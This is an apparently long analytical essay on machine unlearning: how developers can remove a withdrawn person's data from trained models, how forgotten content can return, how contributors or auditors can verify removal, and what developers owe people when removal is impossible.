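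The third method, gradient ascent, reverses training by changing the weights to increase the model's error on the withdrawn record. It is quick because the developer needs only the weights and that record. But the error can rise indefinitely, so the method has no built-in stopping point, and the model may start to fail on everyone else's data well before the developer stops. A gentler version, negative preference optimisation, compares the model with its original version and changes the weights less as the record becomes less probable.

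| Method | Starts from the current weights | Uses the withdrawn record | Uses the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | No | No | Yes |
| Influence update | Yes | Yes | Through the saved curvature matrix |
| Fine-tuning on what remains | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gradient ascent | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of these methods require developers to keep using a record that the contributor has asked them to delete. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) proposes an alternative in which the developer deletes the record at once and works from the remaining data and extra information saved during the original training. Whether that satisfies the contributor depends on what the extra information reveals about the record.

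Even when the result of unlearning looks right, the model may work differently inside from one retrained without the data. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) examined whether models stay accurate along a straight line between one set of weights and another. The results suggest that most approximate methods produce models with this difference.

### Why the weights and the withdrawn record are not enough

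Gradient ascent is attractive because it doesn't need the remaining data, but sometimes no method can remove a person's influence without that data. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) proved this with simple models in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*. Suppose a hospital flags anyone whose blood reading is at least as high as the lowest reading among its known patients. The threshold is 5 whether the patients' readings are 5, 6 and 9 or 5, 8 and 9. When the patient with the 5 withdraws, the threshold should rise to 6 in the first case and 8 in the second. Someone who has only the old threshold and the withdrawn reading can't tell which new threshold is correct.

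The developer could avoid the problem by making the model store more information. For models of this kind, Radić and colleagues show that the information the model must store about the training data grows roughly in proportion to the number of people who may withdraw, and can be as large as the whole dataset. Making it easy for anyone to withdraw would therefore mean storing more in the model about everyone who stays. It seems better to keep the remaining records separately, under proper security.

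Yu and colleagues found that the order of training causes a similar problem. They studied "local methods", which adjust the weights using only the slope of the error on the data to be forgotten. Suppose, for example, that two developers train the one-weight model on the same three records in different orders, and the person who supplied the 8 then withdraws. Each developer runs training backwards, so that every step moves the weight away from the 8 by half the distance between the weight and the 8.

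| Order of training | Final weight | After one step back | After two steps back | Retrained without the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 8 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 3 | 0.5 | −3.25 | 2 |

Both developers are aiming for a weight of 2. One step is too few for the first developer and too many for the second. The gap between the two models grows by half with every step, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, although both developers do the same thing.

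Yu and colleagues proved that this happens in linear regression when the model has more weights than it needs and the developer trains it in two stages. After enough steps $t$, the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is at least

$$C(1+\rho)^{2t}$$

where $C$ and $\rho$ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the size of the steps. In the table, $\rho$ is 0.5. Once the two models are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model.

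Nobody has proved this for large neural networks, so the team tested it. They fine-tuned five language models, with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and polite refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, with the refusals taught first, second, third or last. The other three stages always came in the same order, so retraining without the refusals would have followed the same steps for all four versions. They then tried to make every version forget the refusals, using gradient ascent and two gentler variants.

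The results for gradient ascent on two of Meta's Llama models show how much the order mattered. The score is the drop in the average log probability of refusing, so a higher score means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals in training | Llama, 1 billion weights | Llama, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 |

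In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals had come last. The side effects also varied with the order, and for two of the larger models, the change in accuracy on the mathematics problems differed by more than 20 percentage points. In some cases, two versions that had behaved almost identically before the unlearning began to behave differently within a few steps.

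The order of training also affected whether forgetting one response made the model less likely to give another with the same meaning. In a smaller experiment, the team taught a model two ways of agreeing to the same unsafe requests and one way of refusing, in six different orders, and then made it forget one of the two ways of agreeing. In four of the orders, only that wording became less likely; in the other two, both did. For a contributor, the first outcome would mean that the model no longer repeats a sentence from her record but still gives the same fact in other words.

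These experiments are limited evidence about withdrawal. Yu and colleagues removed a whole stage of about 4,500 examples. Removing a single record requires a much smaller change, so the models might diverge much less. The researchers also didn't measure how far each version was from a retrained model. The result doesn't apply to methods that use the remaining data, certified methods, or systems designed for removal.

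The obstacle is therefore greatest for people who have received a model without its training history. The developer knows the order of the training stages and may still have the data, but a hospital given only the weights lacks both, as would researchers who obtained weights from UK Biobank without access to the original team's records. If someone withdraws consent, these recipients would do better to ask for a new version of the model than to try to unlearn that person's record themselves.

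### When forgotten content comes back

A removal method may also appear to work and then fail later. Developers usually train the model on new data afterward or compress it to run on cheaper computers, and either step can bring back content that seemed to be gone.

Further training can restore forgotten material even when the new data contain none of it. Earlier researchers attributed this mainly to new data on a similar topic, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to similar sentence structure. In its experiments, text about the same people in a different format did not restore the forgotten answers, while text about other people in the same format did. Hospital records follow standard formats, so a routine update with new patients' records might restore forgotten information about an earlier patient, though the experiments didn't involve medical data.

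A model that has unlearned a record may give the answer again after further training, either because some of the record's influence remained or because the model learned the answer from the new data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tests for this by giving the same further training to a model retrained without the record. If only the unlearned model then gives the answer, some of the record's influence had remained.

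How long the developer fine-tunes also matters. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a network that learned the rules of an artificial grammar and then trained on sequences that left out half of those rules. The longer this second training lasted, the more steps the network needed to relearn the missing rules. It took longer to relearn the simplest rules than a new network took to learn them for the first time. This slower relearning is a trace of the earlier training, so the network still differed from one that had never encountered the rules.

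Compressing a model can also bring removed content back, because rounding can undo the changes that unlearning made. To save memory, developers often store each weight with only 4 bits, which allows 16 different values, so they have to round. Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so the compressed weight is the same as it would have been without unlearning. Many unlearning methods are vulnerable to this because they deliberately make small changes to protect the rest of the model.

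Newer methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its forgetting mostly survived compression to 8 and 4 bits, although the models lost some general ability at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports less recovery of forgotten material, using a method that alters only about 0.1% of the weights. The results in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) are more mixed than its summary suggests. On books, exact recall of the forgotten text hardly changed after compression to 4 bits. On news articles, the score rose from 1.1 to 5.8, which is still low but about five times as high.

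A developer who relies on an approximate method should therefore test the compressed version it will release, and test again after each update. Retraining without the record avoids most of this work because the new model has no hidden remnant of the record to recover.

### Whole authors and single patients

Most of the evidence on unlearning in language models comes from attempts to remove much more than one person's record. One common test, TOFU, uses 4,000 question-answer pairs about invented authors. Each author has 20 pairs (*Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, 2025), so removing one author removes 0.5% of the set. One participant's share of UK Biobank is 2,500 times smaller.

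Other tests resemble withdrawal even less. *Position* points out that RWKU, which tests whether a model can forget real-world knowledge, doesn't compare the result with a retrained model. WMDP measures whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and doesn't specify a set of training records to remove. A developer could score well on either test by training the model to refuse to answer, which would leave a contributor's influence in the weights. TOFU's original design does compare the result with a retrained model, though some later studies have left that comparison out.

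These tests are nearly useless for checking whether one ordinary patient's record has been removed. If thousands of similar patients remain in the data, the original model, the unlearned model and a retrained model will all give nearly the same predictions about her, so a developer who did nothing would get almost the same score as one who removed her record perfectly.

Chen and colleagues' hospital data provide some evidence about smaller removals. They removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the records from their Covid-19 model and tested the result with membership inference, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. After a 10% removal, every method scored close to 0.5. After a 1% removal, or roughly 860 patients, the approximate methods scored between 0.73 and 0.80, while the retrained model scored 0.52. The approximate methods worked worst on the smallest removal, probably because they left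 most of the model unchanged. One person is a far smaller removal than 860, so good results from large removals may be weak evidence that a method can remove one person's influence.

Unlearning also tends to work less well for people whose details are unusual. Wei and colleagues studied a collection of emails from the American company Enron, in which phone numbers with a Houston area code appear 135,307 times and one from Allentown appears once. Tests of unlearning on randomly chosen emails will almost never include the Allentown one. The team took a set of emails and made a second version, changing only the area codes to the rarest one. They then trained models on each version and tried to make them forget the emails. Across six methods, three datasets and two language models, the emails with rare details usually leaked at least 20% more than the originals after unlearning.

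*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* reports that a model needs more steps of gradient ascent to forget unusual data than typical data, but can forget unusual data fairly cleanly. Forgetting typical data does more damage to the rest of the model, presumably because the model uses the same patterns for many other people. A developer who chooses the number of steps by testing on typical patients may therefore stop too early for a patient with a rare disease, who could be harmed most by exposure.

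### What removal costs the people who stay

Removing records can make a model worse for other patients, and how much worse depends heavily on the removal method. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that the model ranks a patient with Covid-19 above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also measured how much the share of cases the model detects varies between ethnic groups, where a smaller variation is fairer. The model learned from patients in Oxford, and the team also tested it elsewhere, including in Portsmouth.

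| After removing 10% of records | Accuracy, Oxford | Variation between groups, Oxford | Variation between groups, Portsmouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing removed | 0.880 | 0.060 | 0.087 |
| Retrained | 0.875 | 0.054 | 0.112 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.839 | 0.066 | 0.148 |
| SCRUB, which uses distillation | 0.799 | 0.070 | 0.131 |
| Chen and colleagues' own method | 0.862 | 0.046 | 0.055 |

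Retraining without the records barely affected accuracy, so most of the damage from gradient ascent and SCRUB came from the way they change the weights, not from the loss of data. For a small hospital model, these faster methods therefore save computing time but give patients a less accurate model, and patients would probably rather wait a few hours for a retrained one.

Chen and colleagues' own method reduces the differences between groups as it tries to remove the records, and in Portsmouth it produced a much fairer model than retraining did. The added fairness is valuable, but the model differs too much from a retrained one to count as removal. A hospital that wants both could retrain first and then correct the new model for fairness.

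They also suggest that hospitals watch for falling accuracy after repeated unlearning and retrain at once if it drops by more than 10%. This would protect the remaining patients but not those who withdrew, because a model can stay accurate while their data still influences it.

A method from He and colleagues makes the conflict between the two groups plainer. They observe that some records help a model a great deal, many make no difference and a few make it worse. Their method removes harmful records in full but reduces the weight of helpful ones in the update, so the model keeps some of what it learned from them. The result still meets the certified standard, which allows a small difference, and it outperformed retraining in their tests. But the people whose data were most useful get the least complete removal, which defeats the purpose of the request if they left because they no longer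 wanted to help.

All these removals were spread at random across the patients. Real withdrawals may come mostly from one group, especially if it has a particular reason to object. *Fair Machine Unlearning* (2023) tested deletions from a minority group alone and called this one of its more extreme settings. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) tested deleting half of one group's data and found that a sharded model stayed fairer than the alternatives.

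In the Oxford data, a few withdrawals could leave a group worse off. The model was trained on records from about 86,000 patients, but only 855 had Covid-19, and only 29 of those were Black. If ten of the 29 withdrew, the hospital would lose about 0.01% of its records but about a third of its examples of Covid-19 in Black patients. Retraining without those ten records would completely remove their influence, but the new model could miss more cases among Black patients. No unlearning method can prevent that without keeping something the ten people asked to take back, so the hospital would need to find new volunteers from the same group.

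## Whether a contributor can check that removal happened

Even if a developer removes a record perfectly, the person who withdrew usually has only the developer's word for it. The developer may be making three claims: that it deleted the source record, that it left the record out of later training, and that the record no longer influences the model people use. Evidence for one claim doesn't support the others.

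| Claim | What the contributor can check | What an auditor can check | What a regulator can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source record is gone | The developer's answer when asked what it still holds | Servers and backups that the developer discloses | Legal demands for documents, including from others who received copies |
| Later training left it out | Almost nothing | The list of records used in each training run | Whether the developer disclosed every run |
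| The model in use has lost its influence | The model's answers | The weights and the training procedure | Whether customers use the same model that the auditor saw |

It is easiest to check that data has been excluded from later training when someone other than the developer controls the data. UK Biobank's platform, for example, blocks files that include people who have left. Deletion is harder to confirm, as the downloaded copies of UK Biobank's data showed. It also makes it harder to check whether a record still influences the model, because most tests need the record itself. Once the developer has deleted its copy, the contributor has to supply one, and few biobank volunteers have ever seen their data in the coded form that researchers use.

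### Testing for one person's record

Membership inference relies on the tendency of models to make smaller errors on records from their training data than on new ones. A small error alone proves little, because a typical patient's history is easy to predict even for a model that wasn't trained on it. Stronger tests therefore compare the model's error on a record with the errors of reference models trained the same way without that record. If the model's error is much smaller, the test flags the record as part of the training data.

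Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well this works under nearly ideal conditions. They repeated a late stage of training for OLMo 2, an Ai2 language model with a billion weights, using the same data in the same order, except that they inserted one document, chosen by coin toss, from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs. Ai2's published model served as an almost perfect reference.

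The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once. In 85.4% of pairs, the inserted document gained more in probability than its partner, so a single exposure has a measurable effect. But when the test was set to wrongly flag only 1% of unused documents, it identified 3.8% of the inserted ones. Without a reference model, no test identified more than 1.6%.

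Suppose 10,000 people have withdrawn, and an auditor tests the updated model for each of their records with the same error rates of 3.8% and 1%. The meaning of a result depends on how many of the records are still in the model.

| Withdrawn records still in the model | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance that a flagged record is still there | Chance that a cleared record is still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
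| 20 (0.2%) | 0.8 | 99.8 | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 500 (5%) | 19 | 95 | 17% | 4.9% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 190 | 50 | 79% | 49% |

A flag is fairly good evidence that a record is still in the model if the developer ignores half of all requests, but very weak evidence if the developer rarely misses any. The contributor usually can't tell which kind of developer she is dealing with. She learns even less from a negative result, because the test would clear her record 96% of the time even if the developer had done nothing. If half of the withdrawn records were still in the model, a negative result would lower the chance that hers was among them only from 50% to 49%.

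A record's trace can also fade without any attempt to remove it. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents early in a training stage, and by the end of the stage the documents kept at most 21% of their peak effect because later training had partly overwritten it. The test measures only how well the model predicts the record itself, so the record could still affect predictions about other people.

Chance also strongly affects test results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to use as references. Under typical training conditions, their test ranked a training record above an unused one less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For many records, the result could change if the developer shuffled the same data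 differently.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 records that their test flagged most confidently in one model. Of these, 713 were in the training data, but even the easiest to extract would have taken more than 230,000 attempts to recover with 90% confidence. A developer who shows that nobody can extract a record therefore hasn't shown that its influence is gone.

### Copies, relatives and groups

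A developer that has removed a contributor's data can still fail a membership inference test if the training data includes a near copy from another source. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, trained models on news articles, many of which appear on several sites with small changes. Their test, set to a false-positive rate of 1%, flagged 99.7% of the articles that were absent from the training data but had a near copy in it. Articles without near copies caused few false alarms. Removing the closest copies and retraining didn't solve the problem, though paraphrases with different wording caused far fewer errors.

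That study did not include medical records, but the same thing could happen to a patient whose history is in two hospitals' databases. If one hospital's record is removed and the other remains, a test may still flag the removed one. That would be a false alarm, but the patient might want to know about the second copy.

Groups have a much better chance than individuals of checking whether their data was removed. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a developer trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Thirteen patients who withdrew together could in principle pool their records and run such a test, but they would also need 13 similar records that the developer had never used and a very good reference model. They would need 87 pairs if their only reference were an older published version of the model.

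Comparison records have to come from the same field as the contributor's. When Banaei and colleagues trained a model on scientific papers, it also assigned higher probability to papers held out of training. This increase was nearly twice as large as the extra increase from adding a particular paper to the training data. Patients who compared their records with those of people with other diseases could easily mistake the model's general learning about their disease for use of their data.

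### Planted markers

A contributor can't interpret a flag from a membership inference test without knowing how often the test raises false alarms. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that outsiders can't measure this rate for a large commercial model. They would have to train the same model many times without the record, and they have neither the data nor the money. Estimating the rate from newer documents doesn't work well, because those differ in topic and style from the older training data.

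A random marker, like the canaries that researchers use to detect memorisation, avoids the problem. Suppose a contributor adds a random six-digit number to her record before the developer collects it. She later measures how probable the model considers each of the million possible numbers and ranks them. If the model never trained on her number, it is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands among the top $k$ of $N$ possible numbers is therefore at most

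$$\frac{k}{N}$$

Her number would rank in the top ten by luck at most once in 100,000 times. If it is still there after the developer reports removing her record, she has strong evidence that something went wrong. If it ranks 400,000th instead, the model has probably lost the marker or never learned it.

Many earlier schemes for checking removal used a "backdoor", a set of altered examples that teach the model to make a particular mistake. If the model stops making the mistake after a withdrawal, the contributor concludes that the developer has removed her data. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SMS*, point out that approximate unlearning makes a model forget backdoored examples much faster than genuine ones. The mistake can therefore vanish completely while her real data still influences the model.

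Their own method puts a secret pattern into each genuine example, and the developer trains the model to represent the whole example, including the pattern. This ties the pattern more closely to the data, but the developer has to cooperate during the original training. The team assumes that the developer trains honestly and cheats only when someone asks to withdraw. A less cooperative developer could remove random numbers and patterns before training, perhaps as part of cleaning the data.

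### Why the weights cannot settle the question

An auditor with full access to a model's weights still can't tell from them which records the model was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that training can reach the same weights with or without a given record. This is possible because training usually adjusts the weights according to the average of a small batch of records, and different batches can have the same average.

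Suppose the one-weight model from earlier starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the average of each batch. A batch containing a 4 and an 8 averages 6, so the weight moves to 3. A batch containing a 5 and a 7 would also move it to 3. If the person who supplied the 8 withdraws, retraining without it would give a weight of 2. The developer can instead keep the weight at 3 and rewrite the training log to say that the batch contained the 5 and the 7. An auditor who repeats the step from the log will get 3 and find nothing wrong.

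Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and they did it on standard datasets with small errors at each step. They conclude that neither the final weights nor the versions saved during training can prove removal. The developer can only prove that it followed a particular procedure, and an outsider has to be able to check that it did. They also think forging invalidates definitions of unlearning that require the new weights to be close to those of a retrained model. Forging doesn't affect Ginart and colleagues' definition, which compares the models two procedures tend to produce, but an auditor who sees only one model can't tell which procedure produced it.

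Later work suggests that forging is harder than it first appeared. Computers introduce tiny rounding differences when they repeat a calculation, and a forged step must match the original about as closely as an honest repeat would. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) found that the errors from existing attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger than these rounding differences. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) shows mathematically that the set of data that could replace a record shrinks rapidly as the auditor tolerates less error. A strict auditor could therefore catch the known attacks. But strictness doesn't help much if another person's record is nearly identical, since swapping the two would produce almost no error.

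### Auditing the method

Another approach is to test the developer's removal method on data where the auditor knows the answer. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, did this for several methods:

1. They set aside some data and randomly chose half of it to add to the training set.
2. They trained a model and then used the unlearning method to remove the added half.
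3. From the resulting model, they guessed which data had been in the training set.
4. They repeated this many times and calculated how large epsilon, the measure of the gap between unlearned and retrained models, had to be to explain their correct guesses.

If removal worked perfectly, someone testing the model for traces of the removed data would do no better than chance. The test results are given as epsilon, where a higher number means a weaker guarantee of removal and 5 is already almost no guarantee. The certified methods, which have a mathematical proof, gave results near zero at ordinary settings. Methods without a proof did much worse on a dataset of pictures in 100 categories. Fine-tuning on the remaining data gave an epsilon of at least 81.5, and gradient ascent followed by fine-tuning gave at least 79.5. These figures are for about 2,250 pictures removed together, so they don't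 show how well the methods would remove one.

The worst result, at least 142.5, came from a version of the influence update that does have a proof, though the proof doesn't hold for neural networks. A developer could advertise such a method as certified without lying about the mathematics, and the contributor would still get almost no protection.

The audit can show that a method fails but not that it works. Gradient ascent scored only 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays, though it had failed badly on pictures. One certified method scored about zero even when the team set its permitted epsilon to 100,000, a limit so loose that it guarantees almost nothing. The method may have worked far better than its guarantee required, or the auditors' guesses may have been too weak to detect what remained.

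The cost limits who can run such an audit. Auditing each uncertified method took 50 rounds of training and unlearning to prepare the test and ten more to run it. A hospital could afford that for a small model. Sixty training runs of a model like GPT-4, at the reported $100 million each, would cost $6 billion. An auditor would therefore have to test the method on a smaller model and hope the result carries over.

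### Outputs that imitate removal

A developer who knows that contributors will test a model's answers can fake removal by changing those answers and leaving the rest of the model alone. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built two such deceptions for models that classify images. The first, used when someone asks for a whole category to be removed, retrains only the last layer, which turns the model's internal description of an image into an answer. The second, used for individual pictures, recognises each withdrawn picture and returns an answer borrowed from a similar picture that was never in the training data.

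The deceptions passed tests based on outputs an average of 97.0% of the time for whole categories and 97.7% for individual pictures. The team therefore proposes a test of the model's internal activity. It compares the original and updated models in four ways, including which units respond to a withdrawn picture and which other pictures the model treats as similar. An update passes if at least two of the four measures change more for withdrawn pictures than for ones that stayed. The test was correct in 98.9% of cases for categories and 94.9% for individual pictures, and it rejected more than 99% of the deceptions.

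Comparing the model's internal activity before and after removal gives much better evidence than its answers alone, but an ordinary contributor couldn't do it. The auditor needs both versions of the model, access to their internal activity and the withdrawn pictures. The main experiments on individual pictures removed 10% of the training data at once. If a developer retrained without one ordinary patient out of 500,000, the internal activity might barely change, and the test could wrongly indicate that nothing had been removed. The auditor also has to trust that the developer submitted the same model it runs for customers.

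Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested whether language models could forget data in a way that leaves evidence for the contributor. They compared eleven unlearning methods on how well the model forgot, how well it kept its other abilities, how well it hid which data had been removed, and how clearly the developer could show a change on that data. No method did well on all four. Negative preference optimisation, for example, did well on everything except keeping the model's other abilities, while plain gradient ascent left no clear evidence of removal.

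The developer compares how probable the original and updated models find the withdrawn text and other text. If only the withdrawn text has become much less probable, the developer can cite the difference as evidence of removal. Where a method produces no clear difference, Tiwary and colleagues train the model further to create one. They aim to make each piece of the withdrawn answers about 400 times less probable on average. Retraining the model without an ordinary record would rarely have such a large effect, so the difference shows that the developer changed the model, but not necessarily in the way the contributor asked.

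Outsiders could also use a difference that large to infer what the developer removed. The team hides the difference by letting the original model draft the answers and using the updated model only to reject drafts that contain withdrawn material. In a test with invented authors, this improved the average scores on all four measures, but on news articles the score for retained ability fell from 0.569 to 0.380. More importantly for the contributor, the model that writes the answers is still the one trained on her data, so the developer could show her excellent figures while only filtering the output of an unchanged model.

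### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else, so a developer can use one to prove that it followed the right procedure without showing anyone the data or the model. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this technique to retraining. The developer first publishes a commitment to the dataset, a short code that fixes its contents without revealing them. When someone withdraws, the developer retrains with that person's record multiplied by zero in every calculation and publishes a commitment to the new model. It then proves that running the agreed training steps on the committed data, with that record zeroed out, produces exactly the committed model.

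The system also makes forging harder. Publicly checkable random numbers determine which records go into each batch, so the developer can't search for a convenient substitute. A near copy of the withdrawn record may still turn up in a batch by chance and have almost the same effect. The developer can prove whether a batch contains a record that similar, but removing it too might mean removing another person's data without their agreement.

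So far the team has tested only tiny models: a linear regression with four inputs, and a neural network with about 40 weights (four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs). For the network, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds, and checking the proof took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows with the number of steps, so 10,000 steps would take about 2.6 hours even for this network. A language model with a billion weights is 25 million times larger. The method might soon suit simple risk scores, but it is far from practical for a model like Foresight.

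Even a perfect proof would cover only the data and the model that the developer committed to. It wouldn't show that the developer had destroyed the old model, or that no second copy of the record had entered the dataset under another number. The check for near copies compares other records with the withdrawn one, so the developer has to keep that record, or at least use it once more, to prove its removal.

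### When a test exposes the person it protects

A test that lets a contributor find out whether her record is in a model may let other people find out too. If a psychiatric hospital trains a model on its own patients' records, an employer who confirms that someone's record was used learns that the person was a patient there. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) gives the place where someone received care as an example of what membership in the training data can reveal. It adds that an attacker must already know something about the person, and that the danger is greater when the attacker needs to know only a little.

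Visible evidence of removal can be just as revealing. Tiwary and colleagues point out that a successful deletion shows both that the data was used in training and that the person asked for it to be removed. They warn that their method would carry severe risks for models with published weights, since someone could use the difference it deliberately creates to recover the withdrawn data.

Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how confident anyone, including the contributor, can become from a model's behaviour that it was trained on her record. A developer who protects her well from membership inference, which tries to detect such records, therefore also prevents her from using it to check that her record was removed.

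Secret markers partly avoid this, because only someone who knows the random number can run the test, but if the record leaks, the number leaks with it. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid it more completely, because they concern the procedure and don't require the model to behave differently for anyone. Until they work for larger models, the most practical arrangement is probably to let an auditor run the tests in confidence and tell each contributor only the result, although the contributor then has to trust the auditor.

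### Certificates, logs and access for regulators

Developers can already offer simpler evidence, such as a signed certificate. This shows who made a statement and when, and a digital signature also shows that nobody has altered it since, but neither shows that the statement is true. A certificate is still useful if a false one carries a penalty, because it gives a regulator a specific claim to investigate. It should state separately what happened to the source record, later training runs and existing models. Clarifai's certificate to the FTC reportedly covered the photographs but not the models.

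A training log lists the batches and includes weights saved at intervals, so an auditor can repeat some of the steps and compare the results. But checking a small sample of steps isn't enough. The training stage that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 steps, and a document inserted once affected the model directly in only one or a few of them. If a developer forged a single step and the auditor repeated 1% of the steps at random, the auditor would miss the forgery 99% of the time. The log is much more convincing if the developer commits to the dataset beforehand and uses public random numbers to choose the batches, as in zkUnlearner. Developers could adopt this part of zkUnlearner for larger models because it doesn't require proving every calculation.

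| Evidence | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | Cheap, and makes someone answerable for a definite claim | Rests entirely on the developer's honesty |
| Training log | Lets an auditor repeat the work | The developer may have forged entries or left out a training run |
| Regulator access | Covers staff, servers, unlisted models and the removal method itself | Takes money and expertise, and the public sees only the conclusion |

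Regulators could also send developers test withdrawals. With a biobank's help, a regulator could add artificial records with random markers to a dataset, wait until a developer had trained on them, and then withdraw them like any other participant's. If the developer ignored 5% of requests, 60 test withdrawals would have a 95% chance of including at least one it ignored. The markers would have to leave a strong trace, which might mean repeating each record several times. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers eight times instead of once, the share they detected rose from 6% to 79%. The developer mustn't be able to recognise the test records, or it could take special care with them. Because the test records wouldn't belong to anyone, the test wouldn't expose any real person's membership in the dataset.

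## What developers owe when full removal is impossible

Sometimes a developer can't remove a contributor's influence at all, so an audit has nothing to check. The developer may have lost the rest of the training data, or strangers may have downloaded the weights. Many philosophers think nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, a principle called "ought implies can". If they are right, this developer has no duty to remove the influence, but it may owe the contributor something else.

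### What replaces an impossible duty

Vranas, in *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (2007), defends the principle that "ought" implies "can", but holds that when someone can no longer fulfil a duty, new duties usually replace it. If thieves rob a debtor ten minutes before his nine o'clock deadline to repay a bank, he no longer has a duty to repay it by nine, but he now has to repay it as soon as he can, perhaps with interest.

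In another example, someone has promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but has left it in a distant country. At 8:30 they can buy the only other copy, which the friend would like just as well. They should clearly buy it and hand it over. Vranas argues that if the original duty were still in force, they would owe the friend both copies, which is absurd. Opponents of the principle think that in some cases the original duty lasts until the deadline. But both sides can agree that the duty eventually ends and that other duties typically follow, so a developer can't use the principle to show that it owes nothing.

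The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *What is Tort Law For?*, explains how to work out the new duties. In his example, a father promises to take his children to the beach today, but an emergency prevents it. He should take them tomorrow, or on the next sunny day, or perhaps to the ice rink instead. He still has the reasons he had for going today, such as not disappointing the children, and he should do whatever now serves those reasons best.

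The next-best act depends on why the developer had a duty to remove the data. If a contributor is leaving because she fears exposure, a filter that stops the model from revealing her details may give her most of what she wanted. If she objects to insurers using the model, the filter doesn't help her, and the next-best act is to stop selling the model to insurers. Developers should therefore ask people why they are leaving, without requiring an answer.

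Critics of Gardner's account think it neglects how wrongdoing creates new duties. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons* (2023) tries to rebut this objection, but apologies give the critics some support. The father owes his children an apology only if he was at fault, and apologising does not help get them to the beach. Vranas makes a similar distinction. He says that someone who misses an appointment because of an accident should explain and express regret, but has no wrong to apologise for.

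### When the developer caused the problem

A developer should first confirm that removal is impossible. In Vranas's principle, "can" means having the ability and the opportunity, and a developer that still has the data and the software has both, even if retraining would be expensive. It may argue that the cost is unreasonable, but not that it has no duty because removal is impossible.

Some developers have made removal impossible through their own actions. Vranas describes a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine but boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. Once he is in the air, he no longer has a duty to be in Boston by nine, but he has broken an earlier duty not to do anything that would make him miss the wedding. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey* (2018), Vranas concludes that a father who promised his daughter a Manhattan apartment and then gambled away his fortune likewise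 no longer has a duty to buy it.

Many people think someone can still be obliged to do what they have made themselves unable to do. Mockingbird's *Even Though I Ought To I Kant* (2016), a blog post, quotes researchers who asked people about a friend who had promised a lift to the airport but could no longer give it. When the friend had deliberately caused the problem, 60% thought the friend still ought to provide the lift, compared with 31% when it was an accident. King's *The Culpable Inability Problem for Synchronic and Diachronic ‘Ought Implies Can’* (2019) discusses the same difficulty, that people may still be failing to do what they ought when they have made themselves unable to do it.

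This dispute makes little difference to what a developer should do now, since nobody thinks it should attempt the impossible. It matters more for blame, but both sides can still say that the developer did wrong when it made the choice. A developer that promised people they could leave, and then threw away the training data or published the weights, is like the man on the plane. A developer that trained one model on everyone's records because splitting them up would have made the model miss more tumours made a defensible choice, provided that it had told contributors. Carelessness falls in between, but a developer can't plausibly claim to be surprised by withdrawals, since some people always withdraw. The more a developer is to blame, the more it should be willing to spend on the substitutes.

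### Telling people before they agree

The easiest duty to meet is explaining the limits of withdrawal before anyone joins. Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian professor of health law, argues in *Withdrawing from a biobank brings special challenges* (2008) that consent forms must be frank about how hard it is to pull information back once a biobank has distributed it, because some people won't be comfortable with that. A developer could tell people that if they withdraw, it will delete their record within 30 days, leave it out of every later training run and keep using any model already trained on it until a stated date. This would add a paragraph to the consent form, and some volunteers would decline to join on those terms.

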